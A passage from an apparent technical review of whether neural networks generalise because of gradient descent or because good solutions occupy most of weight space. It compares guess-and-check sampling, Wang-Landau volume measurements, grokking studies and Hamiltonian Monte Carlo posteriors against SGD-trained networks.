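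Within a given range of losses, guess and check performed very similarly to SGD, and much better than linear models. Networks with lower loss generalised better, and so did wider networks. For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues switched to two local searches that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random points near the best solution so far. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the team acknowledged that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Like the zero-temperature Metropolis chain, these searches are optimisers, and the solutions they reach may depend on the path they take.

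The conclusion depends heavily on comparing networks with similar losses. Chiang and colleagues say that SGD would do much better than guess and check without this restriction, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. Suppose that low-loss networks average 95% accuracy and high-loss networks 80%, whichever method found them. If 90% of SGD runs but only 5% of random draws have low loss, the overall averages are 93.5% and 80.8%. They differ by almost 13 points even though the methods have the same average accuracy within each loss range. The volume hypothesis, as this literature usually states it, is about all the weights that fit the training data, so the overall average tests it.

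### How the starting weights held SGD back

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison with several distributions of starting weights. For each distribution and each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. They ran SGD on cross-entropy for 60 passes through the data, with batches of two images and a fixed learning rate.

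With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. Kaiming initialisation, the standard choice, scales each layer's weights according to the number of inputs. With it, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check barely changed.

The difference comes from a symmetry of ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies every output by the same number, without changing the predicted labels. Guess and check uses only the predicted labels, so the scale has no effect on it. But SGD follows the slope of the loss, which depends strongly on the size of the outputs. If the correct class's output exceeds the other's by a margin m, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m).

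Suppose that m is 0.01 in a network with five layers. Drawing the same weights on a scale five times larger multiplies the margin by 5^5, or 3,125, so m becomes about 31. The size of the slope drops from 0.5 to about 3 × 10^−14, and SGD has almost no reason to move once the label is right. Peleg and Hein conclude that Chiang and colleagues were in effect comparing random networks with SGD runs that had stopped early. (Their rerun does not reproduce the large overall advantage for SGD that Chiang and colleagues mention. Differences in how the two teams trained SGD could explain this, since the result is so sensitive to the settings.)

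Changing the scale doesn't change the posterior over functions, but it does change the distribution of functions that SGD finds, so the posterior can't match SGD at every scale.

Early stopping does not fully explain the difference in test accuracy between SGD and guess and check. Peleg and Hein also stopped SGD after one pass from a good initialisation, when its normalised losses were similar to those of guess and check. Among networks with similar losses, SGD still had higher average test accuracy.

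In another experiment, they started SGD from networks found by guess and check that already fitted the training data. SGD improved the test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were no better or worse than those trained from ordinary random weights. For this network and 16 examples, the functions that SGD tends to find therefore occupy only a small part of the region of weight space that fits the training data.

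This counts against the claim that SGD and random sampling are interchangeable, but much less against the idea that the architecture matters. Chance accuracy on a balanced two-class task is about 50%. Guess and check scores 33 points above chance and well-initialised SGD scores 46 points above it, so random sampling alone achieves about 70% of SGD's improvement over chance.

### Two ways of normalising the loss

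Peleg and Hein also questioned how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two outputs. Chiang and colleagues in effect divided g by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). Peleg and Hein divided it by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of g anywhere. At any width, |g(x)|/L is a lower bound on how far an input must move to change its label. They estimated L by the steepest slope at any training or test image, because the true maximum is hard to compute.

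The Frobenius norm can grow with width even if the function stays the same. For example, a layer that copies k signals has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a Frobenius norm of √k, so going from 4 signals to 16 doubles the norm. With three such layers, the normalised output falls by a factor of eight although the classifier has not changed. A wide network may therefore need a larger real margin than a narrow one to fall in the same range of Frobenius-normalised losses, which could make guess and check seem to improve with width.

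Peleg and Hein reproduced that improvement with the Frobenius normalisation. With the Lipschitz normalisation, accuracy within a fixed range of losses instead fell as width increased. They therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which does not depend on either normalisation.

### Width and depth in image classifiers

For the main experiments, Peleg and Hein used a fully connected network, LeNet and a small residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers. The training sets had up to 32 images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. For each method and training-set size, they generated 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four different sets of images.

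Widening the network improved SGD in every setting. Guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement for the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability of fitting the training set stayed constant. SGD found networks with larger margins as width increased, while the margins from guess and check grew only slightly. The benefit of width therefore came from which of the fitting networks SGD found.

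Guess and check's results stay constant as width increases, which is roughly what we would expect from the NNGP. Once a network is wide enough for its prior over functions to be close to the infinite-width limit, widening it further barely changes the posterior. Peleg and Hein object that Mingard and colleagues' infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks, but their own results suggest that a finite network's posterior may change little with width, at least for average accuracy on these small tasks.

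Adding layers made guess and check worse in every setting. SGD stayed the same on the easy task of telling 0 from 7, where it could compensate for the extra depth, but got worse on CIFAR-10 and on the harder task of telling 3 from 5. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture because the harm affects both methods, but they don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

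### A case where guess and check provably fails

In these experiments, guess and check did no worse in wide networks than in narrow ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, by Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, proves that in a simpler model, guess and check can become useless as width grows.

The model is matrix factorisation, which theorists often study in place of a neural network. The learner has to recover an unknown matrix W* from n measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, but W* has low rank, which means that its rows are combinations of only a few different rows. The learner builds its estimate from d matrices:

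W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} ⋯ σ(W_1))

Here d is the depth, σ is an activation function applied to every entry, and the inner dimension k of the matrices is the width. Guess and check accepts a draw if its mean squared error on the measurements falls below a fixed threshold. The generalisation loss is the mean squared error on the combinations of entries that the measurements do not determine.

As a small example, suppose that three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

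| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

If the matrix has rank one, its second row is three times its first and the missing entry must be 6, so a learner biased toward low rank will find that value.

The width theorem applies to networks with no activation or with an activation satisfying σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh. It assumes a prior with independent, symmetrically distributed weights and Kaiming scaling. As the width k tends to infinity with everything else fixed, the probability that an accepted draw has a small generalisation loss converges to the probability for a draw that is not checked against the training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

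The case of two matrices and no activation shows why. Each entry of W is then a sum of k products, one for each hidden unit. Any two entries are uncorrelated, because they differ in at least one of the two independent weights in each product. With many units, the central limit theorem makes the entries jointly Gaussian, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. Three known entries of the small matrix then give no information about the fourth, which has a mean of 0 instead of 6. The general proof treats each column of W as the output of a wide network and uses known results about the infinite-width limit. When the entries are independent Gaussians, the measured combinations of entries are also independent of the unmeasured ones.

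Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues on gradient descent for factorisations with two matrices and no activation. If the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, gradient descent from very small initial weights reaches a low generalisation loss with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together with the theorem on guess and check, this establishes a case in which gradient descent generalises and guess and check does not.

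However, the two procedures start from different distributions. The theorem for gradient descent requires the variance of the starting weights, before Kaiming scaling, to shrink at least as fast as k^−13.5, while the theorem for guess and check keeps it fixed. The result therefore shows that gradient descent from small starting weights can beat guess and check with a standard prior, but it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect as cleanly as a comparison with matched weights would. The threshold is also fixed before the width grows. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that, at any given width, a strict enough threshold might still make guess and check generalise, and they rule this out only under much stronger assumptions.

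Their experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. As width increased, guess and check deteriorated until it was no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent did well at every width. The same happened with tanh. With leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative signals without removing them, guess and check followed the same pattern, but gradient descent did worse than with the other activations.

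In matrix factorisation, the inputs corresponding to different columns are orthogonal, and with an antisymmetric activation the network's outputs for orthogonal inputs become independent as the network widens. Images of the same digit overlap, so the outputs for them remain correlated at any width. Fitting the network to one image therefore constrains its outputs for similar images, and the wide posterior can generalise, as the NNGP did on MNIST.

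### Why depth helps in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues' other theorem shows that depth has the opposite effect. It assumes that W* has rank one and norm one, that there is no activation function, and that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less. The prior is Gaussian, with the weights rescaled so that the product of all the matrices has norm one. Under these conditions, the probability that an accepted draw has a generalisation loss above a constant multiple of the training threshold shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth.

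The proof uses the fact that a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches different directions. As more random matrices are multiplied together, the largest singular value of the product grows relative to the others. For 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the second singular value to the first typically halves with each additional factor, so after ten factors it is about 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, a nearly rank-one matrix with 1, 2 and 3 in the known positions must have a number close to 6 in the fourth.

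If the estimate and W* both have rank one, their difference has rank at most two. The measurement condition then ensures that a small error on the measurements implies a small difference between the two matrices. Draws that are only close to rank one add a small error, which the proof also bounds.

This works only when depth is large compared with width. With 100 × 100 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the second singular value to the first falls by only about 0.5% per factor, so ten factors would barely bring the product closer to rank one. Alexander and colleagues held the width at five and increased the depth to ten, and guess and check approached the performance of gradient descent.

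This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth hurts image classifiers. Depth pushes products of random matrices towards rank one, which is the right bias when the target has rank one. Deep image classifiers have a different bias, and there is no similar reason to expect that bias to suit a task with 16 or 32 images.

### When a narrow teacher made the labels

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a theorem that favours random sampling. As Madhow and Wang (2026) describe it in *Deep lifts*, the theorem covers networks whose weights come from a finite set. A narrow teacher network labels the data without noise, and guess and check draws random weights for a wider student network until it fits those labels. The resulting student typically generalises after far fewer examples than its size would suggest.

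The argument starts from p*, the prior probability that a random student computes the teacher's function. That function always fits the training set, so P(S) is at least p*. A function with an error rate above ε, in contrast, fits n independent examples with probability below e^(−εn). Averaged over training sets, the posterior probability of all such functions is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p*. To bring this down to δ, it is enough to have

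n = [ln(1/p*) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

Pakman and colleagues describe this as choosing from a finite list of about 1/p* functions, however many weights the network has.

A network with one hidden layer shows how large p* can be. Suppose that the teacher and the student both have 20 inputs, one output and no biases, and that each weight is −1, 0 or 1. The teacher has 3 hidden units and the student has 100, so the student has 2,100 weights. The student computes the teacher's function if three of its units copy the teacher's 63 weights and the outgoing weights of the other 97 units are zero. The incoming weights of those 97 units can then take any values, so only 160 of the 2,100 weights are fixed, and p* is at least 3^−160.

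For an error rate of at most 10% with 99% probability, the formula then gives about 1,800 examples. If we had to fix all 2,100 weights, it would give about 23,100. The student generalises with fewer examples than weights because its redundant units can be set in a huge number of ways without changing the function.

With continuous weights, the set of students that copy the teacher exactly has zero volume, because each copied weight must take one exact value. Madhow and Wang solve this problem by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. They give the extra ReLU units strongly negative biases and small incoming weights, which switches these units off and leaves their outgoing weights free. The intervals have to be narrower if the teacher's output is very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and this sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth.

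Their theorem applies when a network of width w and depth d matches the target function to within half of a chosen tolerance. They sample a ReLU network of width W and depth D uniformly from the bounded weights that fit the training data within that tolerance. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it misses by more than the tolerance is at most about

wdWD / n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Their classification results have a similar form.

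Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter m of the n labels, which adds a term of about Wmd/n. They prove this by attaching a small memorising network to the teacher, with one narrow spike for each altered example, which shows that enough volume still fits all the labels. This bound weakens quickly. If 1% of the labels are altered, the extra term reaches 100% at a width of 100, even for a teacher of depth one and ignoring constants.

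### Why the theorems are compatible

Alexander and colleagues hold the data fixed and let the width go to infinity, whereas in the teacher argument the width is fixed and the amount of data grows. In the example with three-valued weights, widening the student from 100 units to 1,000 while keeping 1,800 examples raises the upper bound on the error rate from 10% to 65%. Random guessing on a two-class problem has an expected error rate of 50%, so the bound is no longer useful. It doesn't rule out that guess and check fails in wide networks, but it doesn't show that it will. The bound is also consistent with Peleg and Hein's experiments, in which width made little difference.

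Generalisation also means something different in the two results. The teacher argument assumes that test and training inputs come from the same distribution, so a function that makes many errors will probably make at least one on the training set. In matrix factorisation, the test inputs are orthogonal to every training input. A function can fit all the training data and still be completely wrong on the test inputs, and the counting argument does not rule this out.

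Neither the teacher result nor its extension to continuous weights shows that random sampling matches SGD, because SGD might need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. These guarantees are also of little use for understanding the guess-and-check experiments, which used at most 32 examples. Even for the tiny student above, a useful guarantee required 1,800. Pakman and colleagues propose that the size of the training set explains why studies of the volume hypothesis disagree, but testing this requires measuring volumes far too small to find by guessing.

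## Measuring the volume of good and bad solutions with Wang-Landau sampling

The volume hypothesis is about volumes that we can measure without waiting for random draws to fit the training data. We need the density of states, g(A,Q), which is the volume of weight space where a network labels A training images and Q test images correctly. If each of N weights can only be −1 or +1, g counts weight settings, and its values add up to 2^N. If the weights are real numbers, we have to confine them to a fixed range to keep the volume finite. The entropy is S = ln g.

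With D training images, the interpolating networks are those with A = D. The share of them that get Q test images right is

g(D,Q) / Σ_Q′ g(D,Q′)

If the prior over weights is uniform, this is the posterior probability of that test accuracy under the 0-1 likelihood. Guess and check would eventually give the same distribution.

### A walk that visits every accuracy equally often

Suppose we already knew g. A Metropolis chain whose target density at w is proportional to 1/g(A(w),Q(w)) would spend the same amount of time at every pair of accuracies, because a bin containing g states, each with weight 1/g, has a total weight of 1. We don't know g, so the Wang-Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, starts with a guess and corrects it during the walk:

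1. Set ln g = 0 and a visit counter H = 0 in every bin, and set the increment ln f to 1.
2. Propose new weights, for example by flipping a few binary weights at random, and compute their accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′)), using the current estimate of g.
4. Add ln f to ln g and 1 to H in the bin that the walk now occupies. After a rejection, this is the old bin again.
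5. Once the least-visited bin has at least 80% of the average number of visits, reset H to zero and halve ln f.
6. Repeat from step 2 until ln f is very small.

Each visit to a bin raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return there. If the estimate is too low, the walk keeps coming back until the estimate has risen enough. Early in the run, the estimates change so fast that the walk has no fixed target distribution. Halving ln f makes later updates smaller, which lets the estimates settle.

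Suppose that a network has 100 binary weights, that only one setting of them solves the task, and that the network's energy is the number of weights that differ from this solution. Random draws would find the solution on average once in 2^100 (1.3 × 10^30) attempts. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, calculate that listing this many settings at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. A Wang-Landau walk that flips one weight at a time and already has the right g needs about 40,000 proposals, on average, to get from 50 wrong weights to none.

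The walk estimates the ratios between neighbouring levels, such as the one setting with no wrong weights and the 100 settings with one. Multiplying these moderate ratios gives the tiny ratio between the single solution and the 10^29 settings with 50 wrong weights. A zero-temperature Metropolis chain would also find the solution quickly, but it would not measure the solution's volume.

Real networks are harder than this example. A flat histogram shows that the walk has visited every bin, but one bin may contain several separate regions of weight space, and the walk may have missed some. Comparing independent runs is a partial check, as it is for ordinary chains. The walk also uses the test labels at every step, so it can measure volumes but should not be used to train networks.

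### Two spirals and 40 training points

An early application to generalisation strongly favoured random sampling. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used networks that had to tell which of two intertwined spirals a point belonged to, given 20 training points from each. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units, with between 116 and 258 parameters in total. Every parameter had to stay between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer. The walk made 32 billion proposals for each pair of training and test sets.

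Zhang binned weights by training loss instead of training accuracy and calculated the average test accuracy in each bin. This "equilibrium" accuracy is the expected accuracy of a random network with that loss. It ranged from 83% to 87% across the eight settings, whereas networks trained to the same loss averaged 71% to 78%. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 2,000 narrowed the gap by one to three points.

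This is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result, in which well-initialised SGD generalised better than guess and check. Part of the gap may come from weak training, because all the trained networks used full-batch Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Chiang and colleagues also acknowledged that random networks that fit the data mostly have higher losses than trained ones. Matching the training loss at low values therefore limits the comparison to a small part of the interpolating volume.

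In a separate calculation, Zhang fixed the training accuracy at 100% and put no condition on the loss. The most common test accuracy rose as the networks became deeper and fell as they became wider. Zhang calls the effect of width counter-intuitive and does not explain it.

### How the data shape the volume that fits them

Mele and colleagues measured the density of states, g, over training error alone. Their results can't show which solutions generalise, but they give the probability P(S) that random weights fit the training set. Wang-Landau sampling normally finds g only up to a constant factor. But when the weights are binary and the walk covers the whole range of errors, g must sum to 2^N, which fixes the constant. P(S) is then the number of weight settings with no training errors divided by 2^N.

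For a single-layer network with random inputs and labels from a teacher, the density was a Gaussian centred on 50% error. When the task was to separate real images of 0 and 1, the density fell almost linearly on either side of the centre. Both curves were symmetric because reversing the sign of every weight turns each right answer into a wrong one.

To find out which features of the data matter, they replaced the images with two clouds of points. When the clouds lay in opposite directions from the origin and close together, most weight settings got about half the labels wrong. As the clouds moved apart, this single peak in the distribution of errors split into two, with most settings labelling nearly all the points correctly or nearly all incorrectly. Swapping some of the labels moved the peaks back towards the centre.

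The structure of a task can therefore change P(S) enormously for the same network, which changes both the PAC-Bayes bound on test error and the number of guess-and-check attempts needed.

### Against tuned gradient training

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the spiral study to larger networks and real data. They again changed one weight at a time for the small spiral networks, but this is very slow for large networks because each change requires a new pass through the whole network.

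For the rest they used Wang-Landau molecular dynamics, which, like HMC, moves all the weights at once by simulating the motion of a particle. The force on the particle is −∇S, so it pushes the weights towards losses and accuracies whose estimated volume is small. Random kicks and friction hold the temperature steady.

The force depends on the gradient of the test accuracy, but accuracy jumps whenever a predicted label changes. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the accuracy with a smooth approximation. For each image, they subtracted the largest wrong output from the correct output, multiplied the result by five, and passed it through a sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. After the early part of the run, the approximation changed the accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

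They also used a stronger baseline than the earlier spiral study did. For each network, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes, then averaged the results of 40 to 200 training runs. They used SGD except in the spiral regression task, where it performed much worse than Adam. The table compares the trained networks with the typical random network at the same low training loss.

| Task | Parameters | Training examples | Typical random network, compared with trained ones |
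|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral classification, smallest network | 116 | 40 | Much more accurate |
| Handwritten digits | 362 | 250 | 76% accuracy against 68% |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | Clearly lower test loss |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 43,604 | 2,500 | Clearly more accurate |
| Band gaps of polymers | 38,501 | About 450 | Slightly better or equal |
| Spiral regression, widest network | 1,005,001 | 250 | About equal |

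Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. It supports a strong form of the volume hypothesis, because most networks at a given low loss, measured by volume, generalise at least as well as those that training finds. However, most of the networks studied were small by current standards. The polymer network was the final part of a large pretrained language model whose other weights stayed fixed.

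The advantage shrank as the networks became wider. In spiral regression, it declined steadily from a width of 30 and was gone at 1,000. For house prices, it was almost gone by a width of 100. Yang and colleagues connect this with the Gaussian process limit. Widening the network also helped gradient training relative to random sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

A separate simulation on the digits supports the volume measurements. Yang and colleagues ran ordinary molecular dynamics with the training loss as the energy, at a temperature of 0.005. The loss settled at about 0.04, and the test accuracy slowly climbed towards the 76% that the Wang-Landau calculation predicts at that loss. The accuracy kept rising even among steps with losses between 0.040 and 0.041, so the improvement wasn't just due to a better fit. Given enough time, the gradient and noise moved the network into the volume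 of solutions that generalise better, whereas SGD reached the same loss with an accuracy of 68%.

One remaining mismatch with training is that the sampler kept every weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the network's width. If training takes weights outside this range, the two procedures draw from different sets of networks. Yang and colleagues report that moderate changes to the range didn't alter their results qualitatively.

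### Grokking as slow equilibration

The difference between trained and typical networks is especially large during grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but generalises only after much more training. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, studied this in a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it to learn one of three formulas in arithmetic modulo 67, such as x + y, from half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers. The network grokked two of the formulas and could not learn the third.

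Zhang and colleagues used Wang-Landau molecular dynamics to measure the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no region of small volume separating the memorising networks from the generalising ones. An earlier theory implies such a barrier because it describes grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. At low training loss, the largest volume belonged to networks that generalise, and their advantage over trained networks was much larger than in the earlier studies.

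They compare memorisation to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools quickly gets stuck in a disordered state and then relaxes very slowly towards a more stable one. In the same way, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network first reaches an atypical solution and only later moves to a typical one. As this account predicts, the gap between trained and typical networks was much smaller when they held the size of the weights at a value known to prevent grokking.

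For this task, whether gradient training finds the same functions as the posterior therefore depends on when training stops. At zero training error, the trained network would be hugely different from a random sample at the same loss, but the difference would be much smaller after grokking. The absence of a barrier is less certain, because the measurement reduces weight space to loss and accuracy, and two regions with similar values of both can still be hard to travel between.

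Two networks that give the same labels after grokking can still respond very differently to further training on noisy data. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks that had already learned modular arithmetic then memorised new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the high-volume region kept about 95% accuracy on the original test, whereas networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. The sampled networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank, which means they spread information over more directions.

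### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these results with those from guess and check. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images from two classes, and Pakman and colleagues suspected that random sampling would do better with more data. They measured g(A,Q) for ten-class problems with 30, 300 or 600 training images, which guess and check could not handle.

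Every weight was −1 or +1. The base network had one convolutional layer, 64 hidden units and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. The team tested each network on 10,000 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST.

The walk covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a range ten percentage points wide, chosen to include the peak. Each walker sampled one of several overlapping windows in this range and exchanged weights with neighbouring walkers (replica exchange). Each proposal flipped three to nine weights, and the walkers accepted about 40% of proposals. The walkers stopped once ln f fell to 2^−17. For 300 and 600 images, this took 412 million to 969 million proposals per walker, or 274 to 645 hours.

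Restricting the range saves a lot of time, but a walker can't pass between two groups of interpolating networks that connect only through networks with more than five training errors. Exchanging weights helps only if another walker has already found the other group.

The density of interpolating networks fell steeply on both sides of its peak, so random sampling would almost always give a test accuracy close to the peak. On MNIST, the base network's peak was at 28.5% for 30 images, 66.6% for 300 and 75.0% for 600. Full-batch gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. The table lists the accuracy of random sampling and gradient training's lead in percentage points for all three networks. Each cell gives the values for 30, 300 and 600 images in that order.

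| Dataset and network | Random sampling, % | Lead of full-batch descent | Lead of minibatch SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
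| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Gradient training was ahead in every case. Its lead shrank in all 12 comparisons when the number of images rose from 30 to 300, but in only 8 of the 12 when it rose from 300 to 600. In the other four, the lead grew. These were full-batch descent and SGD with the deeper network on MNIST, and SGD with the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST.

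These exceptions are weak evidence that the lead grows with more data. All four increases are smaller than the uncertainty Pakman and colleagues give for the trained networks' accuracy at 300 images. The lead grew most, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, partly because random sampling gained only 2.4 points from the extra images, compared with 8.4 for the other two networks on MNIST.

Some of the decreases are also less impressive than they look. For the deeper network on Fashion-MNIST, the lead of full-batch gradient descent fell from 11.3 points with 300 images to 5.4 with 600, but almost a third of that fall came from gradient descent's own accuracy dropping from 72.8% to 71.0%.

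### Whether the advantage diminishes

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. But they measure the advantage in percentage points of accuracy, and this gap has to shrink eventually if both methods approach 100%, even if random networks always make twice as many mistakes as gradient-trained ones.

The ratio of error rates doesn't have this problem. The ratios below are arithmetic from the published accuracies of the base network on MNIST.

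| Training images | Random error ÷ full-batch error | Random error ÷ SGD error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 300 | 1.99 | 1.54 |
| 600 | 2.17 | 1.37 |

Random sampling gets worse relative to full-batch descent as the training set grows, although the gap in percentage points more than halves. It gets better relative to minibatch SGD. The comparison with full-batch descent also depends on the dataset. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of the random-sampling error to the full-batch error rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

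The right measure depends on the question. If we want to know whether generalisation needs gradient descent at all, a good measure is the share of gradient descent's improvement over chance that random sampling also achieves. Chance accuracy is 10% here, and for the base network on MNIST, random sampling achieves 38% of full-batch descent's improvement with 30 images, 77% with 300 and 83% with 600. The architecture therefore accounts for most of the improvement with 600 images. But someone who wants to use random samples in place of trained networks would care more that the samples make about twice as many mistakes.

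The result also depends on which optimiser is used for gradient training. With the base network on MNIST and 600 images, SGD reached only 81.7%, compared with 88.5% for full-batch descent. Both used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. SGD's smaller lead over random sampling is therefore partly due to less successful training. The initialisation experiments in the previous section also showed that settings which hinder training can make random sampling appear to perform as well as gradient training.

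### What binary weights change

Binary weights simplify the volume calculation. The number of possible settings is finite, so a uniform prior over them is natural and the investigator doesn't have to choose a range. A layer's weights also can't be rescaled, which removes the symmetry that complicated the comparison of guess and check with SGD.

Training becomes more complicated, however, because gradient descent makes small changes to weights, and a binary weight can only flip. Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which stores a hidden real-valued weight for each binary one. It computes the network's outputs and gradients with the binary weights but applies the updates to the hidden ones, so a binary weight flips only when its hidden weight changes sign.

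Two networks with the same binary weights can therefore train differently if their hidden weights differ. The sampler counts only the binary settings. If trained and random networks disagree, the cause could be a general property of gradient descent or something specific to training through hidden weights. Mele and colleagues note that restricting weights to two values makes learning much harder, so gradient training's advantage might be larger in ordinary networks. The experiments with binary weights can't settle this, and Pakman and colleagues present them as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of modern large-scale training.

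### Whether training-set size explains the disagreement

Pakman and colleagues place Peleg and Hein's experiments in a low-sample regime, where gradient descent has a large advantage, and those of Yang and colleagues in a high-sample regime, where the advantage disappears. They also found that the density of interpolating networks became more sharply peaked as the training set grew. With little data, interpolating networks vary widely in test accuracy, so an optimiser has more room to find unusually good ones.

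The number of training examples can't be the whole explanation. The spiral classifiers had 40 training points, barely more than Peleg and Hein's largest set of 32 images, yet typical random networks did much better than trained ones. Yang and colleagues found random networks eight points ahead of SGD with 250 digits, while Pakman and colleagues found them between 6.5 and 14.9 points behind it with 300.

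Examples per weight might be a better measure. Yang and colleagues' digit classifier had about 0.7 training images per weight, while the base binary network had only 0.008 even with 600 images. This would fit the finding that the high-entropy advantage fades as networks widen, since widening adds weights but no data. The wider binary network has half as many images per weight as the base network, so it provides a rough test. If the ratio mattered, gradient training should have a larger lead there, and it did in 8 of the 12 comparisons. But a low ratio doesn't always favour gradient training. In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, which had only about 0.005 images per weight, SGD and the Gaussian process posterior had nearly the same error.

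The studies also condition on different things. Yang and colleagues compare random and trained networks at the same low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues include every network that labels the training images correctly, however narrowly. Suppose 99% of the interpolating volume has a high loss and a test accuracy of 70%, and the other 1% has a low loss and an accuracy of 90%. If trained networks have a low loss and reach 85%, random sampling is five points better than training at equal loss but about 15 points worse over the whole interpolating volume. Both results could therefore be right for the same network and training set. Separating the effect of conditioning from that of training-set size would require measuring the density over training loss, training accuracy and test accuracy together as the training set grows.

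Extrapolating beyond 600 images is also hard. For the base network on MNIST, doubling the training set from 300 to 600 images cut the lead of full-batch descent by about 19%. If every further doubling did the same, the lead would still be about 3.4 points at 60,000 images, the full training set. If a trained network then had 2% error, a random one would have 5.4%, or 2.7 times as much. With only three training-set sizes, we can't tell whether the lead follows this pattern or disappears much sooner. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement with 10,000 images, which suggests that it might disappear sooner, but their task had only two classes and they used the posterior of an infinitely wide network.

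Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the labels of new inputs as well as on the training set. If we keep the network and the training images but label the test images by a different rule, the same volume of weight space can change from good to bad. They therefore see the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

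## Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains on standard networks

The Wang-Landau studies measured volumes in small or simplified networks. Other researchers have sampled the posteriors of ordinary image and text classifiers. These classifiers can represent too many functions to count, so the researchers compare averaged predictions instead of the probabilities of individual functions. They mostly use the cross-entropy loss at T = 1, so their samples don't have to fit every training example.

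### A posterior that predicted worse than SGD

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of two networks. The first, ResNet-20, is a 20-layer residual network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The second, a CNN-LSTM, combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and labels IMDb film reviews as positive or negative.

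Their sampler was Langevin dynamics with momentum, using minibatch gradients and no accept-reject step. To limit the resulting errors, they scaled the steps separately for each layer and ran the sampler in cycles. The step size fell towards zero during each cycle, and they kept one set of weights at the end of each cycle. For ResNet-20, 1,500 passes through the data produced 27 samples.

At T = 1, the average of these samples predicted less accurately than a single network trained with SGD. This is surprising because averaging usually improves predictions. Lowering the temperature removed the problem. ResNet-20 improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged samples beat both the T = 1 posterior and the SGD network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold-posterior effect.

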